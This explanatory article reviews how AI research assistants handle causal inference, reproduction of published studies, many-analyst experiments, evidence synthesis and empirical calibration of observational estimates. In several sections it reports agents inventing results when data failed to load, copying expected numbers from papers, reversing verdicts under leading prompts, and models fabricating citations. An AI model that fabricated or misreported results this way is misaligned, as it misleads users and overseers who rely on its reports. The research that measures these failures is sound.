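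Every model could work out the causal diagram from the story, but the models differed much more in judging whether the data could identify the effect. On questions with a single correct answer, including whether to decline, GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on an exam modelled on real datasets, and the others scored between 59% and 81%. On a harder exam, GPT-6 Astra scored 90%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85%, and the weakest model, Gemma 4 26B, scored 47%.

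The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data could identify an effect when they couldn't, usually because the model relied on an instrument. In the voting example, this error is tempting because the mail does identify an effect, but only for people who responded to it. The average effect for everyone could be quite different. Leban and colleagues also found that some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. An assistant built on such a model would look excellent when its database contained the necessary variables, but would often answer questions it should decline when they were missing.

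The models' 95% confidence intervals also contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three-quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow. Even GPT-6 Astra had this problem, and it ranked fourth on the harder exam because of it. These intervals only had to allow for chance and noisy measurements, so intervals from real records could be further off.

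GPT-6 Astra's 96% on CausalDS is impressive and makes the earlier results look dated. However, the stories in CausalDS describe the causes, including the hidden ones, so the benchmark measures whether a model can reason correctly about confounders described in the text. An agent working with real records has to identify the confounders first, because a hospital database doesn't explain, for example, that doctors avoid giving a drug to frail patients.

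### Repeating published studies

In other tests, the agent receives a study design and has to carry it out. *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 162 published studies that used MIMIC-IV, a database of emergency and intensive care records from one US hospital. Each agent received a study's methods with the results removed. It had to find the right patients among about 300,000, write and run the analysis, and answer questions about the findings. To succeed, it had to answer every multiple-choice question correctly and match the published direction and statistical significance wherever the study reported them.

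The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 39.9% of the studies. A single mistake made the whole study count as a failure, so studies with more results to reproduce had lower success rates. For individual effect estimates, the best agent matched the published direction and significance 60% of the time. The other models were o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1 and Qwen3-30B, all released in 2025.

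The software around the model, often called a scaffold, mattered as much as the model. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 31% of the studies with one scaffold, 10% with another and 1% with a third. With the third, it often submitted one answer, asked whether to continue, and stopped. A low score on a benchmark like this can therefore reflect a scaffold that suits the model badly more than poor statistical ability.

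Some agents got correct results from invalid selections of patients. Li, He and colleagues used GPT-5 to check samples of the patients that agents had selected, and excluding invalid selections lowered most agents' success rates by two or three percentage points. The smallest model, Qwen3-30B, produced 27 selections that contained invented patient numbers. The check was lenient, since a selection passed unless more than 80% of the sampled patients broke the study's entry criteria. It also couldn't detect eligible patients whom the agent had left out.

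Agents may also fail because published methods are incomplete. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had two newer agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, reproduce 72 coefficients from a paper on immigration and support for social policy. With only the methods section, Claude Code matched the direction and significance of 69% of the coefficients, and Codex 78%. When the agents also had the regression specification, the figures rose to 93% and 98%. With the original code, both reproduced the exact numbers. The paper hadn't explained, for example, that 999,996 in the income column meant the person gave no answer, so a human analyst would have had to guess too.

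Running existing code is easier still, at least for some agents. *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reproduced 93% of 221 results from social science papers when it had the data and code, while Codex with GPT-5.3 reproduced 62%. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and both agents recognised all ten. But when they could also read the published paper, Claude Code recognised only 63% of the impossible tasks and Codex 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it. Ten tasks are too few for precise percentages, but the work of an assistant that knows what answer to expect clearly needs checking.

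None of these studies tests how well agents handle confounding. An agent that perfectly reproduces a confounded published study will get full marks for the same wrong answer.

### Kosmos: sound analysis, weaker interpretation

Kosmos, the research system introduced earlier, chooses many of its own analyses and interprets the results. Its developers, Mitchener and colleagues, asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports, using their own analysis or the literature. They report that the scientists confirmed 79.4% of the statements. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for statements based on the literature, but only 57.9% for interpretations that combined the two.

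Judging from the percentages, only 19 of the statements were interpretations and 11 of those held up, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the reports. Still, the lower accuracy for interpretations is unsurprising, since an association is most easily mistaken for a cause when someone interprets a result. The 85.5% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a scientist who repeats a confounded analysis will get the same number.

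In one analysis, Kosmos's developers gave it public genetic data and told it to use Mendelian randomization to look for proteins that cause fibrosis (a build-up of scar tissue that stiffens the heart), as measured by a type of heart scan. Its analysis suggested that higher blood levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce fibrosis. Researchers who ran the analysis by hand reached the same conclusion, with an effect of −0.258 compared with Kosmos's −0.231. Each analysis found 32 proteins that passed a strict significance threshold, and 31 were the same.

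Neighbouring gene variants are often inherited together, so one variant might affect SOD2 while its neighbour affects the heart. Kosmos planned a colocalisation analysis to test whether a single variant could explain both effects. The analysis failed because the data stored many tiny p-values as zero, two tables had clashing column names, and some necessary information was missing. Kosmos switched to a related method instead of repairing the analysis, and the new method suggested with near certainty that the effects shared a variant. The researchers' own check confirmed this result.

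Kosmos then proposed a mechanism, reporting that one variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule, miR-222, attaches to the SOD2 gene's messenger RNA. Current databases predict no such site at that position, so the specific claim had no support. Other research does suggest that miR-222 regulates SOD2, so the general idea could still be right.

This was mostly a test of estimation, because people had chosen the design and the software. The close match with the human analysis shows that Kosmos followed instructions well, but it can't show that SOD2 protects the heart, because both analyses used the same data and assumed that the variants affect the heart only through SOD2. Laboratory experiments are now testing whether SOD2 has this effect.

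An independent audit, *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), was less favourable. It examined three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated about how cells and tumours respond to radiation, and compared each finding with a null model, which shows how often randomly chosen genes would do as well.

- **DNA repair:** Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA damage response genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps protect against cancer. The data covered four cell lines, and the correlation was −0.40. About 76% of random sets of five genes had a correlation at least as strong, so the audit rejected the claim.
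- **Two genes in breast cancer cells:** Kosmos proposed that the activity of the genes OGT and CDO1 predicts how cells respond. For OGT, the correlation was 0.23, and 34% of random genes did as well. For CDO1 it was 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched.
- **Prostate cancer recurrence:** Kosmos proposed a score based on 12 genes. Among 248 patients, a higher score went with a hazard ratio of 2.46 (p = 0.007). The score ranked patients by risk better than 98% of random scores did, but 37% of random scores had an effect at least as large.

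Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a success, the prostate score as uncertain and the DNA repair claim as false.

The prostate result shows why a null model can be more informative than an ordinary p-value. The p-value of 0.007 makes chance an unlikely explanation. But many genes are more active in fast-growing tumours, which are more likely to return, so a random set of genes can easily predict recurrence. A null model shows whether Kosmos's genes predict recurrence better than random sets do. The random sets are a little like a large group of negative controls, although some of their genes may have real effects.

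The verdict on CDO1 seems too generous. The audit used the same data that Kosmos had analysed. If Kosmos chose CDO1 because it stood out in those data, the gene was bound to stand out again, and about 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well. The claim needs a test in new cells. The audit also covered only three hypotheses in one field, so it can't provide an error rate for Kosmos.

### Same data, different conclusions

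Even when the question and dataset are fixed, an analyst has to decide which people to exclude, how to define the variables, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use. Different reasonable choices can lead to different answers. In one study, 29 teams of researchers tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant effect and nine did not.

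Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a similar experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. The agents tested one hypothesis in each of three datasets: the football data, a US election survey, and a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down. Bertran and colleagues specified the effect to estimate and varied the framing of the task. The framing was neutral, sceptical or favourable to the hypothesis, or encouraged the agent to look for support. The most extreme version explicitly encouraged the agent to try different analyses until one supported the hypothesis.

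A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected those with invented results, serious errors or missing outputs. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. Among those, the share that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points between the sceptical framing and the most extreme one for the election survey, and by 66 points for the programming trial. These figures compare the two ends of the scale, so they don't measure the effect of an ordinary change in wording.

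The agents reached these results through choices that would look normal in a published paper. In the election survey, sceptical agents usually applied the survey's weights, while agents looking for support left them out more often. In the programming trial, agents looking for support removed outliers more often. The largest swing in results came from a randomised trial, so random assignment doesn't remove this problem, even though it deals with confounding.

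The auditor helped, but the runs it accepted still differed widely. It rejected more than half of the runs in which the agent was encouraged to search for support, compared with just over a fifth of the others. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models it evaluated, so it may have judged its own work more leniently.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found a different weakness in newer agents. They asked Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent did the task 20 times with each of three prompts. The first was neutral, the second described the agent as a researcher who believes the hypothesis, and the third told it to choose the defensible approach whose result best fits the hypothesis.

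| Prompt | Claude Code: verdicts of "support" | Claude Code: estimates that significantly support the hypothesis | Codex: verdicts of "support" | Codex: estimates that significantly support the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 19% | 3 of 20 | 23% |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 19% | 4 of 20 | 27% |
| Choose the best fit | 18 of 20 | 26% | 5 of 20 | 25% |

With the last prompt, Claude Code's verdict changed almost completely, although about three-quarters of its estimates still didn't support the hypothesis. A reader who saw only the conclusion wouldn't know this. Claude Code was arguably doing what the user had asked, but anyone who read the report without seeing the prompt could still be misled. Codex's verdict barely changed, so not all current agents respond this way. Merely stating a belief had no clear effect on either agent, though with 20 runs each the study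 could have missed a moderate one.

Bertran and colleagues' agents often changed the analysis itself, while Claude Code, in the other experiment, mostly drew different conclusions from similar estimates. An assistant therefore needs safeguards against both problems.

### Fixed plans, full logs and ranges of results

An agent should write its analysis plan before it sees how the outcome relates to the treatment, and save it somewhere it can't edit. The plan should state the effect to estimate, the design, the variables to adjust for and the main analysis. It should include a rule for interpreting the results, such as requiring a confidence interval that excludes zero in the main analysis. That rule would have made Claude Code's reversed verdicts easy to catch. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code wrote an explicit rule in 12 of its 20 plans, and Codex wrote none.

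Agents don't always keep to their plans. Claude Code planned about 20 statistical models per run and ran about 53. Extra analyses can be useful, but the report has to label them as unplanned. A leading prompt can affect the plan itself. In one run where the prompt stated a belief, Claude Code wrote a weaker rule for declaring support than it had in the matching neutral run. It then declared support with a p-value of exactly 0.050, which the stricter rule would not have allowed. A user can also have an agent write several plans and keep the most convenient one. If a plan fails to adjust for frailty, following it will produce a confounded result.

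The software that runs an agent should log every query, analysis and result, including failed and abandoned ones. The agent shouldn't write this log itself, because its account may be wrong. In Bertran and colleagues' early tests, a software fault stopped some agents from opening the data, but they still wrote confident reports with invented results. An auditor can catch this by comparing the report with the log. The log also reveals problems such as Kosmos's failed colocalisation step and makes it possible to report how many analyses the agent tried.

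Few people will read such logs, because an average Kosmos run executes 42,000 lines of code. In practice, another AI system will have to do most of the checking, and Bertran and colleagues leave open how to evaluate such auditors. Their experiment also shows that a run audited on its own can pass even if someone steered it towards a conclusion. A log of one session doesn't cover other sessions, so someone who runs an agent 20 times and publishes one report can attach a complete and accurate log to it. To prevent this, an organisation would have to log every session on a dataset in one place, which is feasible for a hospital's own database but hard for a public survey that anyone can download.

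Since agents can repeat an analysis with little effort, an assistant can run many defensible versions and report how the results vary. In the immigration study, for example, 77% of the estimates from Claude Code's neutral runs were not statistically significant, 19% significantly supported the hypothesis and 4% significantly contradicted it. Reporting these percentages is much more informative than giving a verdict of "support" or "no support". Bertran and colleagues recommend this approach, which would also make it harder to select one convenient result.

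Someone still has to decide which analyses are defensible, because including poor ones can make a finding look more or less robust than it is. The percentages don't give the probability that the hypothesis is true, because the analyses reuse the same data and overlap heavily. Agents may also explore too few options. In the immigration study, nearly all of both agents' plans used a similar group of 17 to 22 wealthy countries, while human teams tried a wider variety of samples, including some with Eastern Europe. Running several models should help, but only if they don't tend to make the same choices.

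Unmeasured confounding can affect every analysis in the range. In the frailty example with incomplete records, an assistant could report that the drug looked beneficial both with adjustment (risk ratio 0.62) and without it (0.47), even though the drug has no effect.

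## What goes wrong when claims are drawn from published papers

When an assistant answers a question by reading papers, any confounding in those papers carries over to the answer. Publication adds other errors, most of which make findings look stronger than they are.

### Ten teams and a link that doesn't exist

Suppose a food additive has no effect on a disease, and ten teams each look for a link in a different cohort. People who eat more of the additive also smoke more, and all the cohorts record smoking badly, so residual confounding pushes every estimate towards harm. The average estimated risk ratio is 1.15. Each team's log risk ratio has a standard error of 0.10, so an estimated risk ratio must exceed about 1.22 to be statistically significant.

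Suppose ten teams study the same association, and confounding alone would produce a risk ratio of about 1.15. Each team has a 29% chance of finding a statistically significant increase in risk, so about three do, and they publish. The other seven find ratios averaging 1.10, with confidence intervals that include 1, and don't publish. The three published ratios average about 1.30, which is twice the excess risk that confounding alone would produce. The chance that any of the ten teams finds significant protection is less than 1%.

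An assistant that counts papers therefore finds three for harm and none against. Pooling them gives 1.30, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.16 to 1.45. Publishing the other seven results would lower the pooled estimate to 1.15 (1.08 to 1.22), which is still wrong and still significant. Without confounding, ten teams would produce only about one significant result every two rounds, and it would be as likely to show protection as harm. Publication bias hides the null results here, but the published papers agree with each other because of confounding.

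Missing results are also hard to notice. Researchers usually have to register a trial before it starts, so an assistant can search a registry for trials that never reported. But few analyses of existing records are registered, and an assistant would probably find no sign of the seven teams' work.

One way around this is the p-curve, which examines the significant p-values that did appear. Like Jager and Leek's method, it relies on real associations producing more very small p-values than chance does. Bruns and Ioannidis (2016), in *p-Curve and p-Hacking in Observational Research*, argue that it can't reliably separate true effects from null effects that researchers analysed repeatedly until something was significant. A reply, *P-curve won't do your laundry*, defends the p-curve as a test of whether selective reporting could be the only cause of a set of findings. Even if the reply is right,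 neither the p-curve nor Jager and Leek's method can detect confounding. In the additive example, about 70% of the significant p-values would fall below 0.025, against 50% if there were no association. With enough papers, the p-curve would correctly rule out selective reporting as the only cause of the finding, even though the additive is harmless.

### How a finding grows between the data and the citation

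Researchers can also choose which of several correct numbers to report. *Selection in Reported Epidemiological Risks* describes how one dataset might give a relative risk of 1.5 when researchers compare the top fifth of people with the bottom fifth, but only 1.2 or 1.1 when they split people at the median. Researchers tended to compare extreme groups when the underlying risk was small. If an assistant collects headline ratios and ranks them, the ranking will partly reflect which groups researchers chose to compare.

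An assistant can often read only the abstract, because the full paper is behind a paywall. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals claimed their main results in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six journals, covering healthcare, chemistry, agronomy, electronics, sustainability and a branch of mathematics, the claims were weakest in the discussion. In healthcare and chemistry, they were strongest in the abstract. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

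All eight journals belong to one publisher, and a single model did the rating with access to the whole article. The ratings also can't show which section better matched the evidence. But authors usually describe their study's limitations in the discussion, so an assistant working on a health question has good reason to read that section before repeating the abstract.

Abstracts can also contain spin, wording that suggests a treatment helped when the trial found no significant benefit on its main outcomes. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, paired 30 such abstracts from cancer trials with neutral rewrites and asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely each treatment was to help patients. Spin raised the models' ratings by 3.4 points on average, compared with 0.7 for human experts in an earlier study. The increase was 2.0 points in a larger set of abstracts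 for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions.

Those models are old, and newer ones may be less affected by spin. The remedy takes little effort either way. When Yun and colleagues had the models check each cancer abstract for spin before rating the treatment, the effect fell to 1.1 points.

Qualifications can disappear once other papers cite a finding. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* maps the citations in 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Authors who believed in the operation cited one another heavily, while a paper that questioned its effectiveness received only two citations. The review quotes Greenberg, who studied citation networks, describing this process as "the conversion of hypothesis into fact through citation alone."

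An assistant can guard against this by tracing each citation back to data. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced two sets of irrigation claims through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents, looking for citation chains that end in a document that makes the claim without citing anything, or doesn't make the claim at all. An agent is well suited to this work, which is tedious for a person.

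### Several papers on one study

A large cohort can produce dozens of papers, and an assistant that treats each as a separate study will overestimate the support for a claim. In research on swimming pools and childhood asthma, a 2002 paper and a 2003 paper had one study in common. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* also found that five of the six most cited authors worked in one research group.

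Models can recognise that two papers report the same trial and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested GPT-5.5 on three medical claims, including that the drug erenumab prevents migraines. For each claim, they gave the model a report of one trial, a later paper on the same trial, and a paper on a different trial. The model correctly identified the independent paper in all 30 calls that asked for it directly. But in all 15 separate calls that asked it to weigh the evidence, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent support. It handled exact repeats correctly.

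Labelling each paper with its trial and telling the model to combine evidence by trial largely solved the problem for GPT-5.5. In two further cases, its error rate fell from four in five calls to none, and it still gave the independent trial full credit. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, kept making the mistake. All of these cases involved trials, which usually have registration numbers. Cohort papers often lack them, so an assistant may have to match those papers by cohort name, location, dates and number of participants.

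Models are more easily persuaded by a repeated claim when each repetition is worded differently. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), several paraphrases of one document changed a small DeepSeek model's answer 76.5% of the time, compared with 67.6% for different documents. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Gemini Pro accepted all of the false news claims when three reports used different wording, but 76% when the reports were identical. An abstract, a press release and a review can restate one result in three different ways. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), telling models to assess each source's credibility first reduced the effect of repetition but usually didn't remove it.

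A formula in Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gives a rough idea of how much overlapping papers are worth. If *k* estimates have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, together they are worth this many independent estimates:

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

If two papers study the same cohort and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, together they provide as much evidence as 2/1.8, or about 1.1, independent papers. Exact copies have a correlation of 1, so any number of them provide only as much evidence as one paper.

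Separate cohorts can also have correlated errors, because they can share confounding. In the additive example, suppose an assistant expects shared confounding to shift the log ratio by about 0.14 in either direction, on top of each study's chance error of 0.10. The correlation is then 0.14² / (0.14² + 0.10²), or about 0.66. By the formula, the three published cohorts count as 1.3 independent ones, and all ten would count as only 1.4. Grouping papers by cohort is necessary, but it can't correct a bias that every cohort shares.

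The opposite mistake is to ignore every paper after the first. Shao and colleagues gave models artificial puzzles in which two sources each made three reports, and told them to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly even when the errors in the reports were independent, which moved their answers further from the correct probability. A second paper on the same cohort with five more years of follow-up should count as some additional evidence, though less than a paper on a new cohort would.

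### How well assistants judge a body of evidence

Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, asked eight models whether published evidence supported 17 causal claims, such as that poor circulation in the veins causes foot ulcers. Clinicians had judged 11 of the claims to be supported and six to be unsupported. The models got between 9 and 14 right, and six of the eight scored 12 or 13. Answering yes every time would have scored 11. No model rejected more than three of the six unsupported claims. The prompt may have encouraged the models to accept claims, since it asked them to imagine they were trying to provide evidence for the claim.

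The models' citations were worse than their verdicts. Mistral invented all 46 papers it cited. Among the other models, the share of citations whose title matched a real paper ranged from 11% for Qwen to 58% for Gemini Pro. Only 21 of Gemini Pro's 48 citations and 3 of Qwen's 46 were real papers that supported the claim. Llama 4 Maverick had the most correct verdicts, but only one of its 42 citations met that standard. Several of these models worked from memory. Current assistants that search as they go should invent far fewer papers, but searching won't necessarily reduce a tendency to say yes.

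A model can also reach the wrong conclusion when it has the right papers. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit that gathers and appraises research on medical questions. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched 62% of the reviewers' conclusions. It matched 92% when every study on its own supported the reviewers' conclusion, and 41% when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study supported. But the models generally did worst when the reviewers had called an effect uncertain, and telling them to grade each study's design didn't make them sceptical enough.

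SciConBench is a harder test because the system has to find the studies itself. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, turned more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into questions and blocked access to the review that contains the answer. They split each of the system's answers into single facts and compared these with the review. Precision is roughly the share of the system's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions. Recall is the share of the review's conclusions that the system covers. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1.

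On SciConBench (2026), the best system at release, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.508 when it could access the review and 0.337 when it could not. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from finding the answer in the review. The project's website now adds new reviews every month. On 185 recent ones, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.312.

These scores don't mean that most of what the systems write is false. When o3-deep-research couldn't access the review, the review supported 45% of the system's facts, contradicted 6%, and neither supported nor contradicted the rest. The contradictions still matter because 45% to 81% of conclusions contained at least one, depending on the system. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95, so the scoring method doesn't explain the low scores, though nobody has measured how a second team of experts would score.

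Jung and colleagues also read 20 logs to find out what had gone wrong. Six showed problems with finding or choosing sources, and 18 showed problems with combining them, such as treating "very uncertain" evidence as firm or giving effect sizes that appeared in no source. Better search alone would therefore not fix most of the failures.

### How an assistant should weigh papers

Counting should come last. Suppose an assistant searches for the additive and finds five documents, all reporting harm:

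| Document | What checking reveals | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| First paper on cohort A | Smoking recorded only as yes or no | One study, with likely confounding |
| Second paper on cohort A | Same people, three more years of follow-up | An update to the first paper |
| Paper on cohort B | The journal has retracted it | Leave it out |
| Paper on cohort C | Smoking again recorded as yes or no | A second study, with the same likely confounding |
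| Review article | Cites the other four and has no new data | A guide to sources, with no weight of its own |

The five documents come down to two studies with the same weakness.

AI research assistants have to check online whether a paper has been retracted. In Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models without web access identified only 12% to 18% of 161 well-known retracted papers as retracted. They rarely called a sound paper retracted.

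The assistant should search for trials that address the same question, including registered trials that haven't reported results. If there is a large, well-run trial, the answer should usually rest mainly on it, however many cohort papers disagree. In 2003, someone who decided by counting papers on hormone therapy and heart disease would have sided with years of agreeing cohort studies over one big trial. The assistant still needs to check that the trial tested the same treatment and comparison in the same kind of patient.

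For the remaining papers, study design is a reasonable place to start. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a system for psychiatric research, sorts evidence into five levels, with randomised trials at the top, cohort studies in the middle and expert opinion at the bottom. It then checks for other problems, including imprecision, inconsistency and publication bias.

The objection to stopping at the first step is that it throws away good observational work. According to Bruns and Ioannidis, PubMed gains almost 300,000 observational studies a year and only about 20,000 randomised ones, so many questions have only observational evidence. Design labels are also crude. The original analysis of hormone therapy in the Nurses' Health Study and the later reanalysis would both count as cohort studies, though the second had a much better comparison. The smaller of the two vitamin E trials would outrank any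 cohort study, even though the larger trial contradicted its result.

Study design alone is not enough to judge how certain a finding is. Cochrane reviewers use a system called GRADE, in which trials start at high certainty and observational studies at low, and reviewers can then adjust either rating. An assistant can do the same, but it should be wary of raising a study's rating for a large effect, since confounding can produce one too.

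Evidence on whether models can make these finer judgements is mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models rated the strength of evidence in papers on microbes and cancer much as experts did, though they missed some errors and invented others. When Thelwall asked models whether published articles contained "clear errors", Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of articles in every journal, so its answers were useless for telling good papers from bad. Narrower questions will probably work better, such as when follow-up began, whether the study compared new users, what the comparison group took, and how well the data recorded the main confounders.

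## Turning an observational estimate into a calibrated probability

After checking a finding and weighing the papers on it, an assistant has to decide how likely the finding is to hold up. It can start with the average rates at which trials confirm observational findings, but these don't account for what it knows about its own analysis. It can improve the estimate by measuring that analysis's errors on questions with known answers. Before doing any of this, it has to define what the probability refers to.

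### Claims that a trial could settle

The claim "the drug works" is too vague to score, because two people who disagree about it could both say that the same trial proved them right. A trial's result would settle a more specific claim, such as "a trial of this design would find a hazard ratio below 0.9". A complete claim names the patients, treatment, comparator, outcome and length of follow-up, as a target trial protocol does, and also gives the threshold and the date by which the trial must report.

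Slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) list seven trials whose results the RCT-DUPLICATE team predicted from insurance claims before the results were known. These trials show what can go wrong with such predictions. PRONOUNCE stopped early, which made it an easy test, so a prediction should require a minimum number of events in the trial. SEPRA struggled to recruit patients and changed its protocol several times, so a prediction also needs a rule for trials that change. COBRRA-AF, which compares two blood thinners, was still running in April 2026. The team predicts a hazard ratio of 0.69 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.71). If that trial never reports, the prediction should count as void rather than wrong.

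An assistant also has to distinguish the true effect from a trial's estimate of it. The true hazard ratio could be 0.88 while a trial finds 0.93 by chance, and a small trial could find 0.88 without reaching statistical significance. The assistant therefore has to specify whether its probability refers to the true effect, the trial's estimate, or a statistically significant result, because these probabilities can differ a lot.

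### Why a p-value or an interval is not this probability

Suppose an assistant compares patients starting one drug with patients starting another and finds a hazard ratio for death of 0.67. On the log scale this is −0.40, with a standard error of 0.08. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.78, and the p-value is about 0.0000006. The interval and p-value account for sampling error but not confounding, so they aren't enough to conclude that the first drug almost certainly saves lives.

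But a p-value accounts only for chance, not for confounding or for how plausible the effect was beforehand, which is an input to Ioannidis's formula.

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, measured how badly p-values can fail. They repeated three published analyses of drug side effects in similar databases and got broadly similar results. They then ran the analyses on negative controls, which are drugs that aren't believed to cause the side effect. About 5% of these should have had p-values below 0.05. In a cohort study of liver injury, 17 of 34 did. The count was 33 of 46 both in a study comparing people with and without stomach or gut bleeding and in an analysis comparing each patient's time on a drug with their time off it.

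A 95% confidence interval from observational data can also contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*, tested four analyses on outcomes that the drugs don't affect, so the true ratio was 1. For a comparison of two blood thinners that matched patients on a propensity score, 88% of the 95% intervals contained 1. For an unadjusted comparison of the same two drugs, only 47% did. For two analyses of antidepressants, the figures were 60% and 30%.

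### Empirical calibration

One or two negative controls can be hard to interpret. The 2018 paper describes a study of childhood illnesses and multiple sclerosis that used a broken arm, concussion and tonsillectomy as controls. Two of the three were significantly associated with the disease. A reader could dismiss the whole study, trust only its larger effects, or attribute the two associations to chance.

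Empirical calibration uses many controls to measure how wrong the analysis tends to be. The assistant runs exactly the same analysis on each control and records the log ratio, *y*, and its standard error, *s*. Since the true log ratio is zero, *y* consists entirely of error. The method splits this error into a bias, *b*, and chance:

*y* ~ N(*b*, *s*²), where *b* ~ N(μ, σ²)

N(*b*, *s*²) means a normal distribution with mean *b* and standard deviation *s*. The bias *b* is the log ratio that this control would show in an infinitely large study. Across controls, *b* has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. Software finds the μ and σ that best fit the controls' results. If the results vary no more than expected by chance, σ is close to zero.

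To calibrate a new estimate, the assistant subtracts μ and adds σ² to the variance:

calibrated z = (*y* − μ) / √(*s*² + σ²)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. A larger database reduces *s* but not σ, so the calibrated interval stops narrowing once chance error is small.

In the 2014 study, calibration cut the number of significant negative controls to 2 of 34, 5 of 46 and 3 of 46. Schuemie and colleagues calibrated each control using only the others. When they calibrated the original findings, the link between isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, and liver injury remained significant, with an odds ratio of 4.0 and a calibrated p-value of 0.01. The link between the antidepressant sertraline and bleeding was no longer significant. Its odds ratio of 2.2 had looked like very strong evidence, but the average control drug in the same analysis had a ratio of about 2.5.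 The analysis therefore couldn't distinguish sertraline from drugs that don't cause bleeding, though sertraline may still cause it.

The study then took 4,970 papers that reported an effect estimate in the abstract, and 82% of these estimates were statistically significant. Assuming a bias with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25, only 38% of all the estimates stayed significant, so at least 54% of the significant findings lost their significance. Assuming a larger bias, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, only 14% of all the estimates stayed significant.

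The 54% depends on a level of bias that Schuemie and colleagues assumed for these papers rather than measured study by study. The assumed bias was modest compared with what they had measured in three analyses, where σ ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, but better designs can have much less. A finding that loses significance after calibration may still be true, and Schuemie and colleagues warn that calibration probably causes researchers to miss many more real effects.

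Even a small bias can produce statistically significant results in a large database. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* used 22 negative controls, and the fitted bias was centred on a hazard ratio of 1.02, but ten of the controls were significant at a strict threshold of 0.00625. After calibration, none of the controls was significant, and neither was the association between recorded stress and any of the eight skin diseases.

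### A worked example

In the drug comparison with a hazard ratio of 0.67, suppose the assistant repeats its analysis on 50 outcomes that neither drug affects. The errors in their log hazard ratios have a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The analysis therefore tends to favour the first drug, by an amount that varies considerably. Even with unlimited data, the hazard ratios for these outcomes would usually fall anywhere between 0.61 and 1.34.

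The assistant can then calibrate its estimate:

1. **Shift:** −0.40 − (−0.10) = −0.30, which is a hazard ratio of 0.74.
2. **Widen:** √(0.08² + 0.20²) = 0.215, which replaces the standard error of 0.08.
3. **Recalculate the interval:** −0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.215 gives −0.72 to 0.12, or hazard ratios from 0.49 to 1.13.

The p-value rises from 0.0000006 to 0.16. Ten times as many patients would only narrow the interval to about 0.50–1.10. A better comparison would help far more. If the controls had a mean error of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the calibrated estimate would be 0.69, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.83. These figures are realistic, since the matched comparison of blood thinners in the 2018 study had almost exactly this much bias. The errors in the unadjusted comparison had a standard deviation of 0.19.

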